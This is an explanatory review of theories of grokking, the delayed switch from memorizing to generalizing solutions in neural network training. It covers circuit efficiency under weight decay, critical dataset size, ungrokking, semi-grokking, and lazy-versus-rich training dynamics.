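# Theories of competition between memorizing and generalizing solutions during neural network training

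## Two ways to fit the same training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples, the training data, closer to the right answers. A network can often fit the training data almost perfectly in two ways. A memorizing solution stores individual examples and fails on new ones, while a generalizing solution uses a rule that also works on new ones. Since 2022, researchers have proposed theories in which the two solutions compete inside a single network during training, and quantities such as the amount of data determine which one ends up producing the network's answers.

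### A table of sums or a rule

Much of the early evidence comes from addition modulo a prime number, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 + 4 = 2. There are 25 such sums. Suppose a network trains on 15 of them and is tested on the other 10, and that it receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 3 comes after 2. It can store the 15 answers in a lookup table or compute the sum. Its training accuracy, the share of the 15 it gets right, is 100% either way. Its test accuracy, the share of the other 10 it gets right, is 100% if it computes the sum but about 20% if it uses the table, because its answers to unseen sums are guesses.

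Accuracy is too coarse a signal to train on, so training lowers a loss instead. For each question, the network gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log(probability of the right answer) over the training examples. With five possible answers and equal logits, the loss is log 5, or 1.61. If the right answer has a logit of 4 and the others 0, its probability is 93% and the loss is 0.07. If the logit doubles to 8, the probability is 99.9% and the loss is 0.001. Accuracy is perfect in both of the last two cases, but the loss is lower in the second. Training therefore keeps pushing logits up long after the answers are right, and a network usually gets larger logits from larger weights.

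The overall size of the weights is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of their squares: two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. Weight decay is a training penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

total loss = cross-entropy loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

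where α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards large logits and the second makes them expensive, so the weights can settle only where the two pressures balance.

Strictly, that formula is L2 regularization, while weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step. The two are equivalent under plain stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on a sample of the data. They differ under Adam, an optimizer (a rule for updating the weights) that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter showed that Adam rescales the L2 penalty along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they otherwise would. Their variant, AdamW, shrinks all weights at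 the same rate. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, also breaks the equivalence.

### Why the training loss cannot tell them apart

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network can memorize its training data without training slowly or leaving errors. The researchers took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with about 1.6 million weights, still reached 100% training accuracy with no change to the training settings. The same network also reached 100% on the true labels without weight decay or data augmentation.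 Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is about what guessing among ten classes gives.

Training on random labels also took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a far larger dataset, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels across 1,000 classes.

Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks again fitted all the training data, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the remaining pattern and memorized the randomly labeled examples. Evidently, one network can learn both solutions, so the question is partly how much of each it has learned.

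These results contradicted the standard explanation of why networks generalize, which was that the model or its regularization (any device, such as weight decay, that restrains the fit) leaves too little room for memorization. Weight decay raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 86.03%, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. However, AlexNet, an older image network, failed to fit random labels once weight decay was on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still concludes from the experiment that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it has no simple class of models to choose from. Something other than how well a solution fits the training data must therefore determine which solution the network learns.

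### The discovery of grokking

The image experiments compared networks at the end of training. In January 2022, a group at OpenAI reported that a single network could move from the memorizing solution to the generalizing one during training. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the group discovered this by accident. Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop a training run, and that the network had become accurate on sums that were not in its training data.

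In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on some of the entries in tables of mathematical operations, most of them modulo 97, and asked it to fill in the rest. The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting its input and output embeddings. In their best-known run, they trained it on half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. They used the term grokking for a rise in test accuracy that comes long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect.

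The delay typically occurred when the dataset was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize within the allotted steps. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, when training used 25 to 30% of the table, the median time to reach 99% test accuracy grew by 40 to 50% for each 1% of training data removed. The time to fit the training data did not grow this way and stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

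Weight decay also helped, more than halving the data needed for the permutation task compared with most other training changes tested. It isn't essential, though, since the million-step division run used none. On some tables, the network memorized the training entries, much as the image networks had memorized random labels, but never generalized within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, this happened even when it trained on 95% of the entries.

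The basic result has held up, though whether and when a network generalizes depends heavily on chance. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a simpler two-layer network on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97. In one run, training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000 and test accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000. They then ran the same configuration from five random starting points. Four runs grokked, after delays of between 20,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not done so when training stopped at step 400,000. The delay that theories try to predict can therefore vary tenfold with the initial weights alone.

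### The rule inside the network

Test accuracy shows that a network has found some rule, but not which one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule by analyzing a network's internal computations. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, using AdamW with strong weight decay, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The network grokked after about 10,000 epochs. They then looked for the circuit, the part of a network's computation that carries out one solution from input to output.

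The circuit turned out to do addition by rotation. The network first converts each input number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which places it at an angle on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, fixes how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap round. The middle layers then combine the two inputs by the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

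so that the angle for b adds to the angle for a. Finally, for each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine peaks at 1 exactly when c is the correct sum, and it goes into the logit for c.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, and the sum of their waves has one clear peak.

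Nanda and colleagues tested this interpretation by deleting parts of the computation. When they removed the directions that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than a uniform guess among 113 answers. When they kept the five frequencies in the logits and deleted nearly everything else, the loss fell by 70%. This is strong evidence about the networks they examined, and every network in their study that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the same method. Networks in other studies have learned different methods, so "the generalizing solution" is best understood as a family of solutions. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at MIT found a second method that also places the numbers on a circle but combines the sines and cosines differently. The team could assign only about 40% of the algorithms it collected to either method and could not decipher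 the rest.

Once Nanda and colleagues had identified the finished circuit, they used two progress measures to track how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the circuit's frequencies contribute to the logits. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for answers it had previously memorized.

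The two measures divided the main run into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorized. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, and the network did not use the frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses barely moved, while excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. The network was replacing stored answers with computed ones, but neither accuracy curve showed it. From 9,400 to 14,000 the weights shrank sharply, the remaining memorization disappeared and test loss dropped. The sudden change was thus the removal of the memorized answers, since the circuit that computed answers had already been growing for thousands of epochs.

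Four more runs from other starting points went through the same phases. All finished memorizing near epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the network did not grok and excluded loss did not rise, so the circuit seems never to have begun forming. A general rule that grokking requires regularization would conflict with the division run of Power and colleagues, but the result may hold only for this set-up and length of training.

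*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of progress measures so far. It also notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and only then apply them to earlier stages of training. This limits their use for prediction, because someone watching a first run on an unfamiliar task would not know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the switch would come.

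### What a theory of competition must supply

A general theory of which solution wins must identify the candidate solutions precisely enough for experimenters to tell them apart. It must also specify how fast training learns each one and which one training favors if it continues indefinitely. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) contains most of this scheme. In its account, networks learn several patterns at different speeds and eventually favor a slowly learned one that generalizes. Varma and colleagues made this long-run preference measurable by tying it to circuit efficiency, the size of the logits that a circuit produces for a given parameter norm.

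Speed and preference are separate matters, and between them they allow four outcomes.

| Learned first | Preferred in the long run | Test accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | Generalizing | Stays low, then rises (grokking) |
| Memorizing | Memorizing | Stays low |
| Generalizing | Generalizing | Rises along with training accuracy |
| Generalizing | Memorizing | Rises, then falls (transience) |

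Researchers began studying transience as a subject of its own in work on in-context learning, in which a model answers using examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

The table assumes that training goes on long enough. Nanda and colleagues found immediate generalization when they trained on 60% or more of the sums, grokking at 30 to 50%, and no generalization within 40,000 epochs at 10 or 20%. The failures at 10 and 20% could mean that training favors memorization on so small a set, or that the generalizing circuit needed another hundred thousand epochs to form. The fifth run of Manir and Rupa is ambiguous in the same way. It therefore helps to distinguish memorization time, the training needed to fit the data by storing it, from generalization time, the training needed to reach high accuracy on unseen examples. A run shorter than the generalization time provides little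 evidence about which solution training favors in the long run.

With two speeds and a preference to adjust, a theory can reproduce almost any single training curve. How much its success counts for depends on what the researchers already knew when they stated it, and four grades are worth keeping apart:

1. Fitting a known result. The theory accounts for behavior that the researchers had already seen, as the three phases account for grokking.
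2. Naming a new phenomenon before the experiment. Varma and colleagues derived "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked falls back to low test accuracy after further training on a smaller dataset, and went looking for it afterwards. They also raised "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to middling accuracy, as something their theory allowed but did not strictly imply, which makes it a weaker case.
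3. Forecasting numbers for settings left out of the fit. The researchers estimate a formula's constants from some dataset or model sizes and use it to calculate what will happen at others. How hard the test is depends on the distance: a value between two measured points is much easier to hit than one far outside them.
4. Forecasting in a new task or architecture without refitting. A formula with constants estimated from transformers adding modulo 113 would have to give, with those constants untouched, the generalization time of a different kind of network on permutations.

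## Circuit efficiency in modular addition

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by circuit efficiency. A circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same logits from smaller weights, so under weight decay, training can lower the total loss by moving to the more efficient circuit. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn, the network memorizes first and switches later. Their main addition to earlier accounts of this competition is an argument about how each circuit's efficiency changes with the amount of training data.

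### Earlier accounts of the contest

The idea dates back to at least 2021, when, according to *Omnigrok* (2022), Rohin Shah suggested that generalizing solutions reach a lower loss than overfitting ones and so give training a signal to follow. Shah, who later co-led the efficiency paper by Varma and colleagues, first proposed that the network found the generalizing circuit by a random walk. He dropped the random walk in the online discussion of that paper because the circuit turned out to grow smoothly.

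In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) observed one group of neurons displace another in a network trained on sparse parity. Each input in this task is a list of 40 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them, but the network isn't told which three. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples. At each stage of training, they deleted the neurons with the smallest incoming weights, stopping just before the network's answers changed, and counted the neurons that remained. The count fell by orders of magnitude when the network grokked, ending at 6 neurons in three of five runs and 8 in the other two. These few neurons had been about as large as the rest until shortly before the switch, when they grew rapidly while the others shrank.

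A construction with one neuron for each combination of three signs needs eight neurons, and a modified version needs six. Merrill and colleagues also describe a four-neuron construction, but none of their training runs produced it, so training evidently does not always reach the smallest circuit that generalizes.

Before grokking, a transformer learning modular addition did more than recall its training examples. Its test accuracy matched the share of test sums it could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the stored result. Varma and colleagues count this kind of lookup as memorization.

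*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* is more abstract. It models a network as a set of patterns, and each pattern's chance of getting a training example right rises along an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

Here γ is the pattern's maximum level, α is its learning speed and b is the time at which it reaches half that level (this α is unrelated to the strength of weight decay). A fast heuristic generalizes well, a somewhat slower pattern overfits, and a slow pattern generalizes well and overrides the other two on any test example it can handle. Davies, Langosco and Krueger produced either grokking or double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again, by changing only the maximum levels of the two patterns that generalize.

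From this model they argued that a larger network should behave like one that has trained for longer. They trained transformers of increasing width on division modulo 97. As width increased, test loss fell, rose around the width at which the networks could fit the training data, and fell again. They had predicted this new phenomenon before the experiment, so the model receives the second of the four grades. But the model assumes the override and contains no quantity that explains why training favors the slow pattern. It also omits dataset size, so it cannot predict when training would stop favoring that pattern.

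### Three ingredients and two lookup tables

The account of Varma and colleagues has three ingredients:

1. Two families of circuits fit the training data, and only one of them generalizes.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. Training learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

To check that these are sufficient for grokking, they built a simulation with no real network in it. Two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Both give the right answer to every training example. On test examples, the generalizing table gives the right answer and the memorizing table gives a confident wrong one. The logits are a weighted sum,

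logits = w_G × (generalizing table) + w_M × (memorizing table)

and gradient descent can change only the weights.

To control how fast each weight grows, they also made each one a product of two subweights (w_G = w_G1 × w_G2, and likewise for w_M). Each subweight's gradient is proportional to the other subweight, so a product that starts from small values grows slowly at first, then speeds up. They started both first subweights at 0 and set the second to 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing one, which makes the memorizing table's first step 200 times larger.

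This way of slowing the generalizing circuit comes from a blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. The reasoning is that a generalizing circuit has several parts that are of little use without each other, whereas each memorized example lowers the loss by itself. Still, the researchers built in the slow start, and Vikrant Varma said on the podcast AXRP (2024) that the paper leaves open why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also separates the question of which solution wins, which it credits the efficiency theory with explaining, from the length of the delay, which it studies itself.

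In the main run, the generalizing table had a norm of 1 and the memorizing table a norm of 2 at equal weight. The generalizing weight began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing one. Test loss fell late, as in grokking, and the total norm fell with it. Varma and colleagues then removed the second ingredient by raising the generalizing norm to 4. The generalizing weight never grew, and test loss stayed high. When they instead removed the third ingredient by giving both tables the same starting subweights, test loss fell together with training loss. They did not simulate removing the first ingredient, but without a generalizing table nothing could bring test loss down.

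All of this belongs to the first grade, fitting a known result, because the researchers chose the speeds and norms by hand to reproduce a familiar curve. They warn against using the simulation to predict how long real networks take.

### How the two circuits share the logits

Whether the more efficient circuit takes over completely in the simulation depends on how quickly logits grow with the weights.

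In a simple network with κ layers, ReLU activations and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. To multiply a circuit's logits by w, training must therefore multiply its weights by w^(1/κ). If P is the circuit's norm at w = 1, its norm becomes w^(1/κ) × P. Both tables give identical logits on the training data, so the cross-entropy loss depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. With that sum fixed at 1, the best split is the one that minimizes

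(w_G^(1/κ) × P_G)² + (w_M^(1/κ) × P_M)²

With P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, as in the main run, and κ = 1, the penalty is w_G² + 4w_M². It is 1 if all the weight is on the generalizing circuit and 4 if all of it is on the memorizing one. An 80–20 split gives the minimum, 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Putting a little weight on the memorizing circuit lowers the total because each term grows with the square of its weight, so the first small amount adds almost nothing.

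For κ = 2 the expression becomes w_G + 4w_M. A unit of weight adds four times as much on the memorizing circuit as on the generalizing one, however the weight is split, so the generalizing circuit should get all of it. Larger values of κ favor concentration even more. At κ = 4, the 80–20 split gives 2.68, compared with 1 for the generalizing circuit alone.

Varma and colleagues prove in general that when κ < 2, the optimal weights are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)), and every circuit keeps some weight. They also prove that when κ ≥ 2, any circuit less efficient than the best one gets no weight.

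| κ | Generalizing circuit (P = 1) | Memorizing circuit (P = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.2 (the simulation) | 89% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 or more | 100% | 0% |

On AXRP, Varma drew a further prediction from the first three rows. If some memorization survives even on large datasets, a small gap between training and test performance should remain, and researchers should be able to calculate its size for any dataset from measured efficiencies. He said that such a gap exists, but he presented calculating it in advance as an idea for future work. That would be a forecast of the third grade, which predicts numbers for settings left out of the fit.

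Varma and colleagues had expected circuits in actual grokking runs to follow the same power law between norm and logits. In the online discussion, they reported that nearly all the evidence seemed to contradict it and that their attempts at quantitative predictions "fell pretty flat", though they allowed that they might have measured the wrong thing. Even so, the theory's successful predictions are all about directions and thresholds rather than exact values.

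The model also simplifies by giving each circuit its own weights, so the two interact only through the sum of their logits. Varma called this "completely unrealistic" for a trained transformer, where the same weights hold much of the norm before and after the switch.

### The critical dataset size

So far P has been a fixed number for each circuit. The theory can make predictions because P should depend on the amount of training data for the memorizing circuit but not for the generalizing one.

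Suppose a network has trained on D examples and then receives one more. If it already answers the new example correctly, nothing needs to change, and the same weights go on producing the same logits. If it answers wrongly, it must store another exception, which takes more norm. Efficiency should not improve in either case. A network that fitted all D + 1 examples more cheaply would also have fitted the first D more cheaply, and training should have found it already. (This step presumes that training finds the cheapest solution, which, as the parity networks suggest, is not guaranteed.)

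A circuit that adds correctly gets new sums right, so its efficiency stays the same as the dataset grows. A circuit that memorizes loses efficiency with nearly every new example. For a tiny dataset, for example one with fewer than five sums, storing the answers should be more efficient than computing them. The two circuits are equally efficient at some larger size, called the critical dataset size. Training should eventually favor the generalizing circuit above this size and the memorizing circuit below it. If a task has few possible inputs, even the full set of examples may be smaller than the critical size.

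The strength of weight decay does not affect this comparison. The coefficient α multiplies the squared norms of both circuits in the loss. Doubling it lowers the total logit at which the two pressures balance, but it does not change which circuit produces a given logit with a smaller norm, and α does not appear in the formula for the split. The critical dataset size should therefore be the same for any strength above zero, though the switch may take longer when weight decay is weak. This prediction is bold because one would ordinarily expect a heavier penalty on complexity to reduce memorization.

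The argument establishes that a threshold exists but does not predict its value, as Varma confirmed on AXRP. Researchers have to find it by experiment for each task.

### Measuring the cost of each solution

The first prediction was that memorization becomes less efficient as the dataset grows while generalization does not. To test it, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the two circuits. They used one-layer transformers that add modulo 113, the task for which Nanda and colleagues had worked out the rotation method.

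To get pure memorization, they trained networks on random labels. To get pure generalization, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that the rotation method accounted for over 95% of the norm of the logits. For this check, they listed a network's logits for every pair of inputs and every possible answer, about 1.44 million numbers. The rotation method can contribute only patterns of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), and there are 56 distinct ones modulo 113. The trigonometric part of the logits is the part that a combination of these patterns can reproduce.

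The researchers trained many such networks with different random seeds, dataset sizes and strengths of weight decay, and compared the logit of the right answer with the parameter norm. The memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit when they had more examples to store, while the generalizing networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. Both results match the prediction, which earns the second grade because the researchers stated the direction of the relationship before it had been measured, but gave no numbers.

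The weak point is the use of random labels. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on them may memorize differently from one in the early phase of grokking. In real addition, for example, 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have the same answer, so a network that exploits this has fewer separate facts to store. Completely random labels remove this symmetry and may make memorization look less efficient than it is. For this reason, *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives both orders of a pair the same random label in its memorization experiments.

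Efficiency also varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues speculate that many circuits carry out the same algorithm with different efficiencies, for example by using different frequencies, and that the initial weights determine which one training finds. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same periodic computation in circuits that ranged from concentrated in a few neurons to spread over nearly all of them. The spread, however, depended heavily on the learning rule (the optimizer together with the method for assigning credit to each weight) and only a little on the seed. Seeds could still matter for efficiency, because the number of neurons in use is not the same as norm per logit. But Varma and colleagues used AdamW throughout, so the efficiencies they measured may partly depend on that choice.

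### Ungrokking

If training favors memorization below the critical dataset size, it should do so even in a network that already generalizes. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete table of sums and then continued training on a small subset of it. They predicted that test accuracy would collapse sharply as the subset shrank past a certain size, and that this size would not depend on weight decay.

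All three things happened. Accuracy on the training subset stayed perfect throughout, while test accuracy ended near zero for small subsets and remained high for larger ones. The curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost identical. The change in test accuracy was only partly sharp, though. With subsets of about 800 to 1,000 sums, some runs ended at roughly 70%, and among networks with the same norm, accuracy changed smoothly with subset size.

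Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new data. Here, however, the researchers only removed examples, and every remaining example was consistent with the rule the network had already learned.

Some rival theories of grokking have trouble explaining this result. One holds that the delay is the time the network needs to find a good representation of the numbers. A grokked network already has that representation, and the theory gives no reason why it should lose it. Another holds that training wanders at random among solutions that fit equally well. Under this theory, ungrokking should occur only if a network can wander away from the generalizing solution. But then it should eventually do so even without any change in the data, and networks that stayed on the same data kept generalizing, often for much longer than they had taken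 to grok. These comparisons come from the paper that proposed the efficiency theory, which adds that explanations based on spikes in the loss or on large initial weights make no prediction about ungrokking.

Ungrokking is the theory's best result. It clearly meets the second grade, since the theory required it and no one had reported it before. The threshold's independence from weight decay comes close to the third grade, because a researcher who measured the threshold at one strength of weight decay could predict it at the others without adjusting any constants. Ungrokking also occurred when the experiment was repeated on nine more tasks involving modular arithmetic and the combination of permutations, and on most of them the threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay. These results do not reach the fourth grade because the researchers had to measure the threshold separately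 for each task.

Varma and colleagues conjectured that efficiency might also explain why in-context learning fades in some models trained without weight decay and persists in models trained with it.

### Semi-grokking

Close to the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. With P equal for both, an even split between them minimizes the weight decay penalty if κ is below 2, while relying entirely on one circuit minimizes it if κ is above 2. The theory therefore allows semi-grokking, in which a network settles on a mixture and reaches middling test accuracy, but does not imply it, because the network might instead grok fully or fail to grok. Taken literally, the formula even counts against semi-grokking, since κ is the number of layers and the transformers in question have more than two layers of weights. But the power law had already failed in these networks, so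 the formula is weak evidence either for or against semi-grokking.

Semi-grokking was difficult to find because generalization time rises steeply as data become scarce and the critical size varies with the random seed. The researchers therefore chose 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and ran ten seeds at each. They hoped that chance would produce a few runs with evenly matched circuits. Of the 200 runs, at least 6 clearly ended in semi-grokking. One of the examples they show finished with a test accuracy of 83%.

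Many other runs plateaued at middling accuracy only temporarily. In one, trained on 1,532 sums, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as the parameter norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suggest that the network had learned a more efficient generalizing circuit. They also guess that many of the 6 runs would have fully generalized with more training. In that case, semi-grokking would be a long pause rather than the stable mixture the theory describes. The prediction belongs in the second grade but is the weakest of the four, because only 3% of the runs showed the effect and those runs also had unpredicted spikes in test accuracy.

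These very long runs also help explain why the networks of Nanda and colleagues failed to generalize from 10 or 20% of the sums. Varma and colleagues trained nearly the same network on 12 to 16%, and many runs generalized fully after millions of epochs, so the networks trained on 20% almost certainly just needed more training. A network can need far more data than the critical dataset size to generalize in a run of ordinary length.

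The critical dataset size also depends on where training starts. One network trained from random weights on about 2,000 sums reached a test accuracy of about 70%. Networks that had already grokked fell to the same accuracy only when trained further on just 800 to 1,000 sums. In every such comparison, the network that started from the grokked solution ended with the lower training loss, so training from random weights had missed a better solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

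### Replications and complications

Huang and colleagues tested similar one-layer transformers on the same task, with 11 seeds for each combination of size and data. Networks of width 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 sums, but networks of width 32 needed 4,000. For both widths, accuracy was middling across a range of about 1,000 sums below that point, which they identify as semi-grokking. These results give semi-grokking some support, but the curves average over seeds, so a middling value could also come from a mix of runs that succeed and runs that fail. They do show one network of width 32 that settled at moderate accuracy. They also inferred the critical size from final accuracy instead of measuring efficiency, so limited training time may have inflated it. And they use "ungrokking" for networks that never generalize, so they did not test whether a network that has generalized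 can go back to memorizing.

The theory has also been useful outside arithmetic. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) trained transformers on simple facts and on conclusions that follow from combining them. A memorizing circuit has to store every conclusion separately, while a generalizing circuit stores each simple fact at most twice and combines them when necessary. The speed of grokking should therefore depend on the ratio of conclusions to simple facts rather than on the size of the dataset. Grokking did come sooner as the ratio rose, and adding data at a constant ratio did not change its speed. The researchers used circuit efficiency to explain these results only after seeing them, so this is weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction would be. The results do show that extra data favors generalization only if it adds more to what the memorizing circuit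 must store than to what the generalizing circuit must store.

Evidence on the parameter norm is mixed. The norm should usually fall if a more efficient circuit takes over. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) examined 14 runs that grokked after a delay and found a smaller norm at generalization than at memorization in all of them, with a median ratio of 0.42. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report grokking while the norm was rising, both with and without weight decay, which they consider a refutation of norm-based explanations. However, they replaced softmax with StableMax, under which the probability of a wrong answer shrinks far more slowly as the right logit grows. Enlarging the logits therefore keeps reducing the loss for much longer, and the norm could rise even while the network moves to a more efficient circuit. Their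 result still shows that grokking can occur without a falling norm.

Singh and colleagues also claim to have produced grokking below the critical dataset size. They first trained a teacher network to add modulo 113. A second network then learned addition modulo 107 from 20% of the sums, with the teacher's output probabilities as additional targets, a technique called knowledge distillation. It generalized quickly, but without the teacher it had failed to generalize within 30,000 iterations. However, they put the critical size at 25% of the table, and Varma and colleagues had seen networks generalize from half as much, so 25% is only the share needed to generalize within tens of thousands of steps. Distillation did shorten the generalization time, but because it changes the training targets, the experiment provides little evidence about which circuit the ordinary loss favors.

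*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) is also relevant to the claim that the strength of weight decay does not matter. Networks that learned two or three tasks at once took roughly 28,000 to 45,000 steps to grok with a weight decay of 0.2 to 0.3. At 0.1, they took about 98,000 steps for two tasks and 152,000 for three. The theory permits this change in timing, but anyone who had stopped training at 60,000 steps would have concluded that weaker weight decay favors memorization.

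*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) found that changing only the strength of weight decay moved networks between memorization, generalization and collapse. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) found similar regimes in a simpler network trained on 368 of the 529 sums modulo 23. With the data fixed, the learning rate and weight decay together determined whether the network memorized, grokked, forgot or never fitted the data. In the example of forgetting, weight decay was about ten times as strong as in the example of grokking, and training accuracy peaked at 95% before falling to 20%.

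Collapse of this kind does not contradict Varma and colleagues. If the penalty is strong enough, the loss is lowest with no working circuit, and the theorem about the split does not cover that case. The memorizing regions are harder to interpret. Those networks may have needed more training time, and the example runs in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* also differ in learning rate and use squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. The independence from weight decay is best read as a claim about the final state, at strengths that still let the network fit its data. Within those limits, the ungrokking curves remain the most direct test.

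A deeper objection is that parameter norm may be the wrong measure of a circuit's efficiency. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) argues that it is a poor proxy for the complexity of what a network has learned. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites work by Golechha which found that the norm alone cannot explain grokking and that activation sparsity tracks generalization better. Varma and colleagues knew that their account was incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. On AXRP, Varma suggested other resources that circuits might compete for, such as the number of weights they occupy or their robustness to interference from other circuits. Whatever the resource, memorizing more examples should use more of it, so the same test should apply. A network that grokked without weight decay would be trained further on smaller and smaller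 subsets of the data to find the size at which it ungroks. Varma agreed that the theory predicts such a threshold, but he did not report looking for one.

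## Grokking without weight decay

Circuit efficiency can explain why a network abandons a memorizing solution only if training penalizes large weights. Without weight decay, the total loss is just the cross-entropy loss, which a network that already gets every training example right can lower by scaling up its existing weights. Yet some networks grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. Rival accounts attribute the delay in generalization to slow feature learning, an unstable optimizer, rounding errors, or regions of weight space that are hard to leave during training.

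### Fixed features first, learned features later

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that a network groks when it fits its training data with the features it started with and learns better ones only afterwards. Training is "lazy" when the weights w stay so close to their initial values w₀ that the output is nearly linear in the change:

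f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly each weight affects the output for input x. In lazy training, its entries act as fixed features of the input, and the network learns only how to weigh them. If the random initial features suit the task badly, the network can fit the training data with them but cannot generalize. In rich training, the features themselves change.

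Kumar and colleagues' main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns y = ½(β · x)², where x is a list of D random numbers and β is a fixed direction the network must learn. The network needs on the order of D² examples if it keeps its initial features, but only on the order of D if it learns new ones. They therefore expected grokking at dataset sizes between the two, and found it with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. With 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. In the grokking run, test loss first rose because the network fit the data partly with a linear function, although the target has no linear component. Test loss fell once the weights began to line up with β.

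The decisive experiment multiplies the network's output by a constant. A large constant lets tiny weight changes produce large output changes, which keeps training lazy. Raising the constant lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, even though the initial parameter norm was the same. The result held on the polynomial task, on handwritten digits and on the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. *Position* (2025) lists other changes with the same effect, such as larger targets or smaller initial weights, and treats grokking as a symptom of poor initialization. Efficiency theory does not predict these results, because multiplying the output makes both circuits more efficient by the same factor and so should not affect which one training favors. The theory also has no formula for the timing.

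Kumar and colleagues propose that weight decay speeds up grokking by moving the weights out of the region where the linear approximation holds, regardless of which solution has the smaller weight norm. In the transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising the output constant from 0.5 to 1.4 restored it, as they had expected.

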